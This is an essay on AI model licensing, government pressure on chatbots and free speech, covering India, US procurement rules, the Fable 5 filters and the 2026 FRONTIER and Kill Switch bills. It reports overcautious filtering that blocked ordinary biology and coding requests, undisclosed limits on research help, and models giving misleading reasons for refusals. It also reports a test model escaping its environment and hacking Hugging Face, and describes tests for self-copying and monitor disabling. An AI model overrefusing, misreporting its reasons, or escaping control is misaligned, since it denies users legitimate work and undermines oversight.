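In February 2024 a user asked Gemini, Google's chatbot, whether India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, was a fascist. Gemini replied that some experts had described his policies as fascist. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, a junior minister for information technology, said the answer broke India's internet rules and several provisions of its criminal law. Google said Gemini was not always reliable on political subjects.

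On 1 March, about a week after the minister's complaint, the ministry issued an advisory telling platforms to get the government's "explicit permission" before offering under-tested or unreliable AI models to Indian users. It also told platforms to label such models as fallible and make sure that they did not threaten the integrity of elections. A general election was due to begin the next month. Chandrasekhar soon explained that the advisory was aimed at large platforms, not start-ups, and many lawyers doubted that an advisory could create a licensing requirement. On 15 March the ministry replaced it with a version that still required labels but no longer required platforms to get permission.

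British councils acquired a licensing power for fire safety and later used it to censor films. In India, the complaint about a chatbot's political answer came first, and the technical-sounding criterion of unreliability followed. Regulators had other reasons to worry about unreliable chatbots before an election, so the timing doesn't prove that the ministry wanted to punish Google. But the criterion would have let an official refuse a model over that answer without mentioning Modi. The rule didn't last long enough to show how officials would have used it.

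An American official made a similar complaint with no approval system in place. In 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, began a legal campaign against AI companies whose chatbots had ranked Donald Trump last in a comparison of presidents. Two First Amendment experts consulted for Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* (2025) thought the companies had a strong legal position because of *Vullo*, the case about New York's insurance regulator. Indian companies had no equally clear precedent, and a company that needs an official's permission for its next model might not want to rely on one anyway.

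### Opinions as a condition of purchase

The US government has set explicit criteria for models' opinions, but only for the models it buys. In July 2025 Trump signed an order on "preventing woke AI" that lets federal agencies buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of dogma that developers should keep out of answers, so the criteria cover viewpoint as well as accuracy. A vendor that breaks the terms can lose the contract and have to pay for removing the model.

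In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance telling agencies to write the two principles into contracts and to ask vendors for documents such as acceptable-use policies and model descriptions. The order itself lets vendors show that they are open about ideological judgements by disclosing a model's standing instructions or specifications. An agency could therefore approve a model mostly by reviewing documents, and a vendor might keep some opinions in the model as long as users could find out about them. This is much milder than China's system of question banks, though a hostile agency could presumably demand more.

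In *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, McMullan and Frazier (2026) explain that the government has more freedom as a buyer than as a regulator, because it may decline to buy products that don't meet its specifications. They think a law forcing every developer to forbid "wokeness" and certify its models as unbiased would almost immediately run into the First Amendment. But they report that the order has led to a copycat bill in Congress and another that passed Iowa's lower house.

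Purchasing rules can also affect people outside government if a developer finds it easier to train one model for everyone, but this effect would be hard to prove. OpenAI changed its policies to emphasise "intellectual freedom" in February 2025, soon after the new administration took office and five months before the order. It may have been anticipating the government's wishes, responding to users who disliked refusals, or both.

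Like China's filing system, the purchasing rule had political criteria from the start, so neither is an example of drift. The rule would become one if officials also used its criteria to decide whether a model could be released to the public. There is no public evidence that they did this when they reviewed Fable 5.

### Fable 5 after its return

SpeechMap is an open research project that measures how models respond when users ask them to write contentious speech. After Fable 5 returned in July 2026 with its new filter, SpeechMap ran its usual prompts on the model. *Algorithmic Prior Restraint*, a SpeechMap essay that its author drafted with Fable 5's help, reports that responses changed on only a small fraction of the prompts.

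Anthropic introduced the filters voluntarily, but the department's testers later reviewed them in private, so outsiders could no longer tell whether Anthropic or the department was responsible for a refusal. Three explanations of the biology filter fit the public record: officials may have asked for nothing, they may have been ready to ask but found the existing filter strict enough, or they may have demanded a filter that Anthropic already had. The user sees the same refusal in each case, and if a company complies before anyone asks, there may be no document to discover.

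Anthropic's account suggests that much of the restriction was its own choice. The company says it deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless so that a disguised attack is less likely to get through, and that it made this "safety margin" much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) adds that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because it judged that the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months.

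*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that in independent tests in June, Fable 5 scored 93.18 per cent on a set of graduate-level science questions, the second-best result. When refusals were counted as failures, its score fell to 55.56 per cent and its rank to 94th. Anthropic had also been limiting the model's help with research on frontier language models without telling users. The programmer Simon Willison recorded that the company apologised after an outcry and made those limits visible. Anthropic introduced these restrictions before the government intervened, and they withheld far more scientific help from users than any restrictions officials are known to have requested.

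The government's review did affect programmers, because the new filter caught more of their routine coding and debugging requests. Anthropic has since loosened its filters, although SpeechMap had argued that it would not be able to loosen those for hacking in any meaningful way after what happened to it in June. On 7 August Anthropic announced a change that diverted about 85 per cent fewer biology questions to a weaker model. On 1 September it released Fable 5.1. Some users could expect roughly 60 per cent fewer interruptions over cybersecurity with the new model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that another Anthropic model, Opus 5, also diverts cybersecurity requests less often than Fable 5 and allows everyday defensive work such as scanning code for vulnerabilities.

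Officials may have approved each of these changes in private, so the author's complaint about accountability still stands. But the filters became less intrusive within three months of a government review, which is poor evidence of drift. The figures come mostly from the company itself, and they measure how often a filter interrupts people, not whether it targets the right things.

### Why a filter for weapons catches ordinary science

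A filter for dangerous biology has to judge a question by its subject and apparent purpose, but harmless work often uses the same facts as dangerous work. Anthropic points out that making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, after isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure drop sharply. Someone who wants a weapon can describe the project as drug research, and a real drug researcher's questions may look just as suspicious.

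The problem is worse because attackers are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 out of a million biology questions come from people planning harm, and that a filter catches 99 per cent of those while wrongly blocking 1 per cent of the others. It blocks 99 dangerous questions and 9,999 harmless ones, so about 99 per cent of the questions it blocks are harmless. A regulator worried about the one dangerous question that got through can ask for a stricter filter, which will block more lawful discussion even though the official subject is still biological weapons.

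Once a filter exists, changing what it blocks is also easy. Anthropic's biology filter follows written rules about what to block. To narrow it, staff rewrote the rules, produced new training examples from them and retrained the filter. Providers in China use classification models to look for the 31 official risks. Developers could train either kind of filter to recognise arguments about election fraud. McMullan and Frazier see a similar opportunity in "AI constitutions", the documents in which some developers set out the values their models should have. A legislator's assistant can edit such a document without an engineer's help.

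Other safety requirements do not depend on the subject of a model's answers, or depend on it much less.

| Requirement | What an inspector examines | How it could become a control on content |
|---|---|---|
| Security of the model weights | Access records, locks and how the servers are set up | Hardly at all, unless officials use a security failing as a pretext |
| Limits on autonomous behaviour | What the model did in a test, such as copying itself or disabling a monitor | Examiners might treat a stated opinion as a sign of dangerous intentions |
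| Incident reporting | Records of thefts, accidents and serious misuse | The law might define forbidden content as an incident |
| Tests of dangerous knowledge | Answers to questions on a chosen subject | Officials might add questions on other subjects |

Weight security is the easiest requirement to separate from control over what models say, because an inspector can check it without reading any of the model's answers. Even China's standard has a few requirements of this kind. Providers must keep the systems that train a model separate from those that serve users, audit their code and check the model for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change its behaviour. None of these requirements depends on the standard's list of political risks.

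Autonomous behaviour is a little harder to test without judging speech, because an examiner usually gives the model a task in words and may read its written reasoning to understand what it was trying to do. But the result depends on what the model did, such as whether it copied a file to a forbidden server, and not on the political views it expresses.

Incident reporting stays separate from speech control only if the law defines incidents by what happened, such as a theft of model weights or an attack on a hospital's computers. China's Interim Measures require providers to report illegal content, and users who engage in illegal activities, to the authorities. This duty can lead a company to report users for their opinions, even though it sounds much like a duty to report cyberattacks.

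### Are narrow filters censorship?

MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative campaign group, accused Anthropic of selling "censorship in the name of safety" because Fable 5's filters had blocked seemingly innocent requests. The usual reply is that a hazard filter blocks help with a dangerous task whatever the user's opinions. The same biology filter applies to someone who wants to ban virology research and someone who wants to double its funding. Both keep the right to publish, and a weaker model handles the requests that Fable 5 will not. In a summary of its own tests, Anthropic reports that the model rarely refuses harmless requests outside the hazardous fields, including those on bias.

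The reply is persuasive that the filters are neutral between viewpoints, but in June it was much less persuasive that they were narrow. According to SpeechMap, journalists triggered the filters by asking what mitochondria are. More than a hundred security executives signed an open letter urging the government to lift its controls, arguing that the behaviour the government objected to was ordinary defensive work, such as finding a bug and writing the fix. Even a filter that is neutral between opinions can make it much harder to learn or write about a subject.

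SpeechMap compares this to a tax on writing about certain topics. It acknowledges that people can still write without the model, but expects this to matter less as more writing passes through AI, and notes that press licensing also left people free to speak in the town square. The size of the burden depends on the alternatives. As long as competing models have different filters, a biology student whom Fable 5 refuses can ask another one. If every developer had to use the same government-approved filter, switching models would not help, and a mistake in the filter would affect nearly everyone.

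An over-broad biology filter is still a case of strictness, not drift, though that won't comfort a biologist who cannot use the model.

### How to tell whether an approval system has drifted

Refusals on political subjects would not be enough to show that an approval system controls what models say, because models already refused some political requests before the government reviewed any of them. In March 2026 the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its decisions on content, asked ten commercial models for flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) reports that the models refused 14 per cent of the requests about countries that permit such criticism and 34 per cent of those about countries that restrict it. In an example from AP's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (2026), Claude would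 write a pamphlet against Trump or King Charles, but not against China's leader or the king of Thailand.

The queries all came from Australia, so the models were not adapting to the law where the user was. According to AEI's *Chilling Political Dissent*, the Oversight Board said it could not determine the cause. The models may have learned the pattern from text written under censorship, or developers may have been cautious about countries where criticism is a crime. The Oversight Board's *An Export We Don't Want* reports that the gap in refusals disappeared when researchers asked the models for an opinion instead of a flyer. It also warns that the models' stated reasons for refusing were often misleading, so a model's answer about whether the government told it to refuse would be unreliable.

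These figures are a useful baseline because the tests took place before the June order. Researchers could repeat the tests after each official review and compare reviewed models with models that no government had reviewed, much as economists used foreign films to study Hollywood's Production Code. If refusals to criticise American officials rose from 14 per cent to a hypothetical 20 per cent in the reviewed models and 15 per cent in the others, the review might account for the extra five points. The comparison would underestimate the effect if unreviewed companies copied the reviewed ones to avoid trouble.

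Counting refusals would also miss less obvious changes. The Future of Free Speech, a research organisation, found that outright refusals had become rare, and attributed differences between models mainly to their developers' choices. When its partners at Princeton asked for a social media post against a position, some models wrote one in favour of it 22 per cent of the time. A government could gain more from that sort of change than from a refusal, which tells users that something is off limits. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a pseudonymous test of how often the filter blocked harmless academic questions, warns that results may also soon be out of date, because the company can retune the filter on its servers without changing the model.

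Documents would be stronger evidence than a small statistical shift. A letter asking a developer to soften its model's answers about tariffs would show drift toward controlling speech, even if the developer refused. A new government test category with no plausible connection to physical harm or security would also show it, as would an approval that arrived only after a model's political answers had changed. But if agencies added "misinformation" to their classified benchmark of hacking abilities, the public might not find out.

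## How could an AI licence be designed to verify safety and leave content alone?

If a statute lists the hazards an agency may test for, a developer can go to court when the agency tests for something unlisted, such as "misinformation". The other safeguards depend on that list, because a judge cannot tell whether a condition is relevant or a refusal justified without knowing what the licence is for. Britain's 1909 cinema Act set no such limit on licence conditions, so judges had little basis for overruling the councils that issued the licences.

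### Keeping the licence to its subject

A detailed American list of hazards appears in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill would not make developers get a licence for a model, but it would let the commerce secretary suspend one that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk must be that the model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

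- The model gives help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available.
- With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

An official would struggle to fit a political opinion into any of these. The bill also excludes information that people can already get in much the same form, but only if the source is not a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model), so a developer could not use the exclusion by pointing to a rival's model. That may be awkward, because good open-weight models exist abroad. Stout (2026) notes in *Open Models, Closed Minds* that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that even sceptics rated highly, a week before the bill was introduced.

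A closed list leaves out hazards nobody foresaw, and Congress may take years to add one. A statute could let the agency add a hazard for six months, after which the addition would lapse unless Congress voted to keep it.

Licence conditions need the same limit. Otherwise an official could test only for weapons and then demand something else before granting approval. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by requiring the secretary to lift any part of an order that the risk no longer justifies. An express ban would be clearer, like Ireland's in 1923, which forbade councils to attach conditions about the character of films to cinema licences. But under such a ban, an agency that found a serious but unlisted fault could not make the developer fix it.

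Limits on a licence's formal conditions don't stop officials from making private requests. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, suggests requiring officials to disclose relevant communications with AI companies, with protection for classified and private information. It made the suggestion while criticising the Great American AI Act, a broad discussion draft from mid-2026 that would only have the commerce secretary study official pressure on AI companies. With a disclosure rule, the public would have learned what Commerce asked of Anthropic in June, but companies might also become more guarded about reporting weaknesses in their models.

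Developers also need a published standard for passing the test. In *What Should Be Done*, his essay on the June shutdown, former White House staffer Dean Ball points out that officials will otherwise refuse whenever a company asks to release a strong model. Publishing is riskiest for hacking tests, such as the classified benchmark in Trump's June order, because attackers and developers could exploit the test if they saw the questions.

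An agency could publish the subjects its licensing test covers, the marking guide and the pass mark while keeping the current questions secret. A court-appointed expert with a security clearance could check that the questions match the published subjects. Publishing the rules doesn't by itself keep politics out of the test. China, for example, publishes pass rates for political answers.

The FRONTIER Act is weak here because it requires a technical assessment before a final order only if the secretary has published methods for assessing the risk, which the assessment must then use. A secretary who wants more discretion therefore has a reason not to publish any.

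### Who tests, who decides and who explains

A body that both tests models and decides whether to license them will be reluctant to admit that its tests were wrong. Maryland's film exhibitors had to ask members of the same board to reconsider before they could sue. Separating testing from licensing requires more staff, and there are hardly enough experts for one of those jobs. Ball reports that the government hired someone with experience at both OpenAI and Anthropic to run CAISI, its AI testing centre, and that senior officials fired him within days. A separate licensing body may also defer to the testers, as London's councillors did to the film board.

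Under the FRONTIER Act, private "independent verification organisations" would assess the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. They would report at least every six months, and the commerce secretary would decide on any suspension. But an under secretary appointed by the commerce secretary would license the verifiers. The department would have to revoke a verifier's licence if the models it had verified turned out to be too risky, unless the verifier had warned of the problem and recommended an adequate fix. The grounds for revocation do not include exaggerating a danger, which repeats the bias that made drug officials slow in the 1970s.

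The verifiers' test is also looser than the list of hazards, because they would judge whether a model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its catastrophic risk. Weighing benefits is sensible, since drug officials had to do it to keep insulin on sale, but a verifier who disliked a model's politics could put a lower value on its benefits.

Written reasons would answer the main complaint about the June letter, which gave none. They would take time to write. Some of the detail would also have to go in a confidential annex, because a detailed account of how someone defeated a safeguard would show others how to do it again. The FRONTIER Act requires the secretary to publish final orders, with redactions. A provisional order needs only a "preliminary basis", which the secretary gives to the developer and Congress but need not publish.

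### Deadlines, proof and expiry

American courts might not require *Freedman*'s safeguards for a licence on model weights. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) argues for building First Amendment protections into any such licence anyway, because it is unclear whether weights are speech. That seems right even if they are not, since the protections also guard against ordinary delay and favouritism.

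A fixed deadline prevents an agency from refusing a model by never deciding. It can also rush examiners, and drugs that the FDA approved just before its deadlines may have caused more safety problems than other drugs. A single extension, which only a judge could grant and only for tests the agency names, would give examiners more time without letting them delay indefinitely.

The burden of proof is harder to assign, because approval regulation puts it on the company and *Freedman* puts it on the censor. A statute could divide it. The developer would have to submit a complete file of test results, safeguards and security plans before the agency made a decision. The agency would then have to prove a listed hazard to refuse a licence. The drawback is that the agency may lose a case about a danger that is real but too new to prove.

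Prompt court review keeps an exhibitor from winning a case only after the film's season is over. But a judge who can watch a film in an afternoon may struggle to assess a biology evaluation, some of it classified, in two weeks. Sending all cases to one court with its own technical advisers would help. Mark (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, adds that the law must define when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model, because due process applies only from that point. A clear choice would be the moment the developer files a complete application.

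The licensing statute should expire, as the English press Act did, rather than each licence, as with British cinemas. An AI licence could last as long as the model, subject to suspension on new evidence, under a law that ends after five years unless renewed. But a lapse might leave the public unprotected, and legislators can use a renewal to widen the law. A critic of licensing would object to the FRONTIER Act, under which individual orders expire but the Act itself does not.

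### A timetable with dates

Suppose a statute with these features is in force, and a developer submits a complete file on 1 March 2027. It wants to offer the model on its own servers and to publish the weights. The agency has 30 days to decide, and a court must rule two weeks later.

| Date in 2027 | Hosted access | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The 30 days begin | The 30 days begin |
| 31 March | The agency must approve or go to court. If it does neither, the developer may launch the next day | The agency must approve or go to court. If it does neither, the weights stay private and the developer can ask the court to rule |
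| 14 April | The judge must rule. If there is no ruling, the developer may launch | The judge must rule, or allow 30 more days for tests that the agency names |
| 14 May | The agency can still seek a suspension if it has new evidence | The judge must rule, and the developer wins unless the agency has proved a listed hazard |

If the agency does not respond to an application in time, hosted access can be permitted by default because the developer can switch the model off, as Anthropic did with Fable within hours. Under the earlier model of a regulator's errors, refusing a release that officials can undo requires a higher risk than refusing one they cannot. Permission by default also gives the agency a reason to finish its review.

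Published weights are different because the developer loses control of them, as Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. If developers could release weights whenever the agency failed to answer in time, an understaffed agency could let a dangerous model out permanently by falling behind. Under this timetable, if the agency doesn't answer in time, the question goes to a judge, and the agency still has to prove its case.

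The distinction isn't perfect. Switching off a hosted model does not take back a weapon recipe that someone copied in the first week, so filters for biological weapons information need to work before launch. And blocking a model's publication prevents little harm if an equally capable foreign model can already be downloaded.

The developer could open hosted access on 1 April, so the public could use the model while the argument about weights continued. Australia's game censors had no such intermediate option until 2013. Researchers would also learn from six weeks of real use whether the feared misuse was happening.

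This timetable would probably break *Freedman*'s rule that any restraint must be brief if it were applied to a film. In 1968 the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that gave officials 50 to 57 days. The hosted branch takes at most 44 days in all, but the open-weight branch can take 74, and it keeps the restraint in place even if the agency has not acted. To uphold the longer wait, a court would have to decide either that weights are not expression or that the wait is justified because a release cannot be undone.

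The second argument is reasonable, but it sets no limit on delay. Judge Warren relied on it to stop the hydrogen bomb article, and an agency could use it to request one-month extensions indefinitely. Allowing only one extension, for named tests, is a compromise between following the film rule and guarding against a disaster. It works only if judges keep to their own deadline, and a legislature cannot easily force them to.

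Even a 44-day timetable is expensive for developers. Ball writes that they earn back much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up. If that period is four months, the timetable could take up more than a third of it.

### Aircraft, drugs and reactors

Mark and Scher offer three American agencies as models for approving AI. Each examines something that a film board does not.

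| Agency | When a company needs permission | What examiners can measure | A possible equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | For the design, then for making copies of it | Whether the structure and systems withstand specified loads and failures | Testing one version of a model, then checking that customers get that version |
| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Before trials on people, then before sale, with monitoring afterwards | What happens to patients who take the drug, compared with those who do not | Comparing what novices achieve with and without the model |
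| Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | Before construction, then before operation | Whether safety systems would prevent or contain an accident | Checking whether security would stop a thief, or the model itself, from getting the weights out |

A test can show whether an aircraft wing holds the required load, but no experiment can settle a disagreement between two honest examiners on a film board, because they are judging whether viewers ought to see the work.

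The nuclear licensing model is the safest for speech, because an inspector can check containment without reading anything the AI writes. The drug licensing model is the most useful for dangerous knowledge, because a trial can measure what the AI enables people to do, whereas an examiner who grades its answers about viruses is doing something close to a censor's work. In such a trial, two groups of novices attempt a harmless laboratory task, one with the AI and one without. These trials are slow and need many volunteers, and the task has to resemble the dangerous one closely enough to be informative.

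These agencies built their standards on long experience of crashes, side effects and reactor faults. Mark and Scher note that Congress created the FAA after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. They also warn that ordinary rulemaking may be too slow for AI. A regulator is not guaranteed to be independent just because its subject is technical. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two of the planes later crashed, killing 346 people.

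The Cato Institute (2026) expects an AI version of the FDA to punish companies out of political favour, and considers the risk especially high for a product that people use to express themselves. Better measurement would make this harder but not impossible, because officials would have to justify punishing a company whose product had passed the test.

### Doing without a licence

Registration gives officials information but no power to refuse permission, as with encryption source code after 2000. The FRONTIER Act would require every developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years to pay a fee and file a yearly statement naming its owners and a contact. Each developer would also have to publish its safety framework, hire an outside auditor each year to check that it follows the framework, and report critical safety incidents within 72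 hours. But registration alone cannot stop a dangerous release, and compulsory disclosure raises its own speech questions, as Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) point out in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*.

Ball prefers audits by private bodies that the government licenses. Such bodies could pay experts more than an agency can and buy computing power faster. He would have them audit the company rather than each model, since developers release models often and may soon update the weights every hour. That is a serious objection to the timetable above, which assumes that developers have a finished model to submit. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan had already argued for regulating large developers as organisations. This approach takes attention away from a model's answers but puts it on the applicant, as licensing printers did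 in 1662.

The government could make certification compulsory or reward companies that obtain it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes protecting certified developers from lawsuits over misuse by their customers. Ball concedes that auditors would at first mostly check whether a company follows its own safety plan. He also discloses that he was affiliated with Fathom, an organisation that promotes such auditors, and was about to join OpenAI.

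Developers could avoid giving officials a formal veto by setting up an industry board like Britain's film board, paying it fees and agreeing not to release what it rejects. The board could start quickly, and its rules might gradually loosen, as the film board's did. But rivals would be judging one another's products, and the developer of a rejected model might be unable to appeal in court, because the First Amendment restrains only the government. Once officials or insurers expected the board's certificate, it would be a licensing authority in practice.

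Rules on use control what people do with a model, not the model itself. dri.es' *Responsibility follows control* compares this with road safety, where manufacturers certify that their cars meet government standards, drivers need a licence and bars can lose their licences. For biological weapons, the most useful control may be outside AI. Ball supports screening orders for synthetic DNA, which could stop a would-be attacker who already has a recipe. Such rules barely affect speech, but they cannot restrain a model that acts on its own.

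Liability comes closest to what Blackstone recommended, since no official sees the model before release. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, thinks the threat of liability would give consequences to a developer's other duties, but notes that someone still has to write a workable liability standard.

### The bills and proposals of 2026

Two leading developers proposed different forms of government testing in June. According to Khan, OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* would make a government evaluation compulsory before release, but the evaluators could not block the model, and the developer could release it if the evaluators missed their deadline. Khan concludes that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up. Anthropic proposed testing similar to aviation's, in which the government could block or reverse a deployment that failed.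 Such a veto is less of a threat to a developer that expects to pass than to a newcomer.

The two main bills followed on 23 July. The Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the House sent the bill, H.R. 9925, to two committees the same day. Both bills will expire unless they pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, though sponsors can reintroduce them.

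If the FRONTIER Act's emergency procedure had applied in June 2026, Commerce would have had to conclude, at least provisionally, that Fable 5 presented an imminent catastrophic risk. Before issuing an order, it would have had to give Anthropic a chance to fix the fault or explain in writing why there was no time. Anthropic could have demanded a hearing, at which the secretary would have had to show "adequate evidence". The secretary would have had to decide within 30 days of receiving the request, and the provisional order could have lasted 45 days, until 27 July.

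No court could have examined the evidence before a final order. Until then, a court could have heard only a constitutional challenge to the emergency section or to the secretary's structure or authority under the Act, which may not cover a complaint that a particular order was revenge for a model's opinions. Fable returned on 1 July, so the episode could have ended before any judge considered whether the shutdown was justified. Final orders last 90 days and can be renewed on a new finding. A court could overturn one only under a standard lenient to the government, for example if the order was arbitrary.

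The bill's best protection against drift is a clause making this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Under that clause, the Commerce Department could not have sent its June letter on that ground, though it might still have sent one on another, such as military intelligence.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, would give a similar power to the homeland security secretary. Developers would have to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems (Office of Rep. Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The secretary could order them to use it, in proportion to the severity of the incident. The bill would cover companies generating at least $500 million a year (Office of Rep. Lieu's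 *OpenAI cyber incident fuels Capitol Hill action*, 2026). Penalties could reach $20 million per violation (Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*).

Developers cannot shut down weights that other people have downloaded, so the duty to keep a working shutdown switch could amount to a ban on open release unless Congress made an exception. The two bills also conflict, because the FRONTIER Act would deny effect to any other law authorising such restrictions unless that law expressly referred to the Act's emergency section.

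The Center for American Progress accepts that the president may need a temporary power to restrict a model. It wants safeguards, namely compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override, to apply whatever legal authority officials use and to cover open-weight models too. This would close the gap that the FRONTIER Act leaves for restrictions on other grounds. In October, Londono (2026) made a similar complaint from the libertarian side in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, arguing that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits and endangers protected expression. Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* (2026) mentions a report that the White House might consider an independent regulator, and a call from Google DeepMind's chief executive for a dedicated oversight body.

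### Is any licence worth the risk?

Opponents of licensing can agree that these safeguards would help and still doubt that Congress would enact them or that officials would respect them. A start-up may run out of money during months of negotiation with an agency that a large company could afford. Khan calls compulsory audits and evaluations a "tollbooth" for a start-up trying to reach the frontier. High spending thresholds spare small firms at first, but a firm then faces the full cost of compliance just as it begins to challenge the leaders.

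A government can more easily use licensing as political leverage when safety is hard to measure. Khan points out that researchers have no agreed way to measure loss of control, or recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development. Without a reliable test, a regulator will rely on judgement, which gives developers a reason to go along with the regulator on other matters. This is a strong argument against licensing based on those two risks today, but a weaker one against licensing based on hacking, because an examiner can count the systems a model breaks into.

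The case for a licence is that damages cannot compensate people who have died in an epidemic, and their families could not collect more than the developer owns. A company that might cause a trillion dollars of harm but has only a hundred billion in assets would bear at most a tenth of the loss, so the threat of a lawsuit will not make it careful enough. Mark and Scher add that governments usually regulate after a disaster, which may be too late for an AI system that people can no longer control. These arguments support requiring a licence only for the rare harms that nobody could compensate or reverse, and a list of hazards would limit the licence to those same harms. In *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts prior restraint on similar terms, for the leading labs' biggest models and with formal procedures that officials would find hard to abuse.

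A licence for release can also come too late. The incident that prompted the AI Kill Switch Act happened during testing, when an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Requiring permission to release the model would not have prevented that. For this reason, the FRONTIER Act's emergency power covers development and internal use. Officials overseeing those activities have much less reason to read what a model tells the public.
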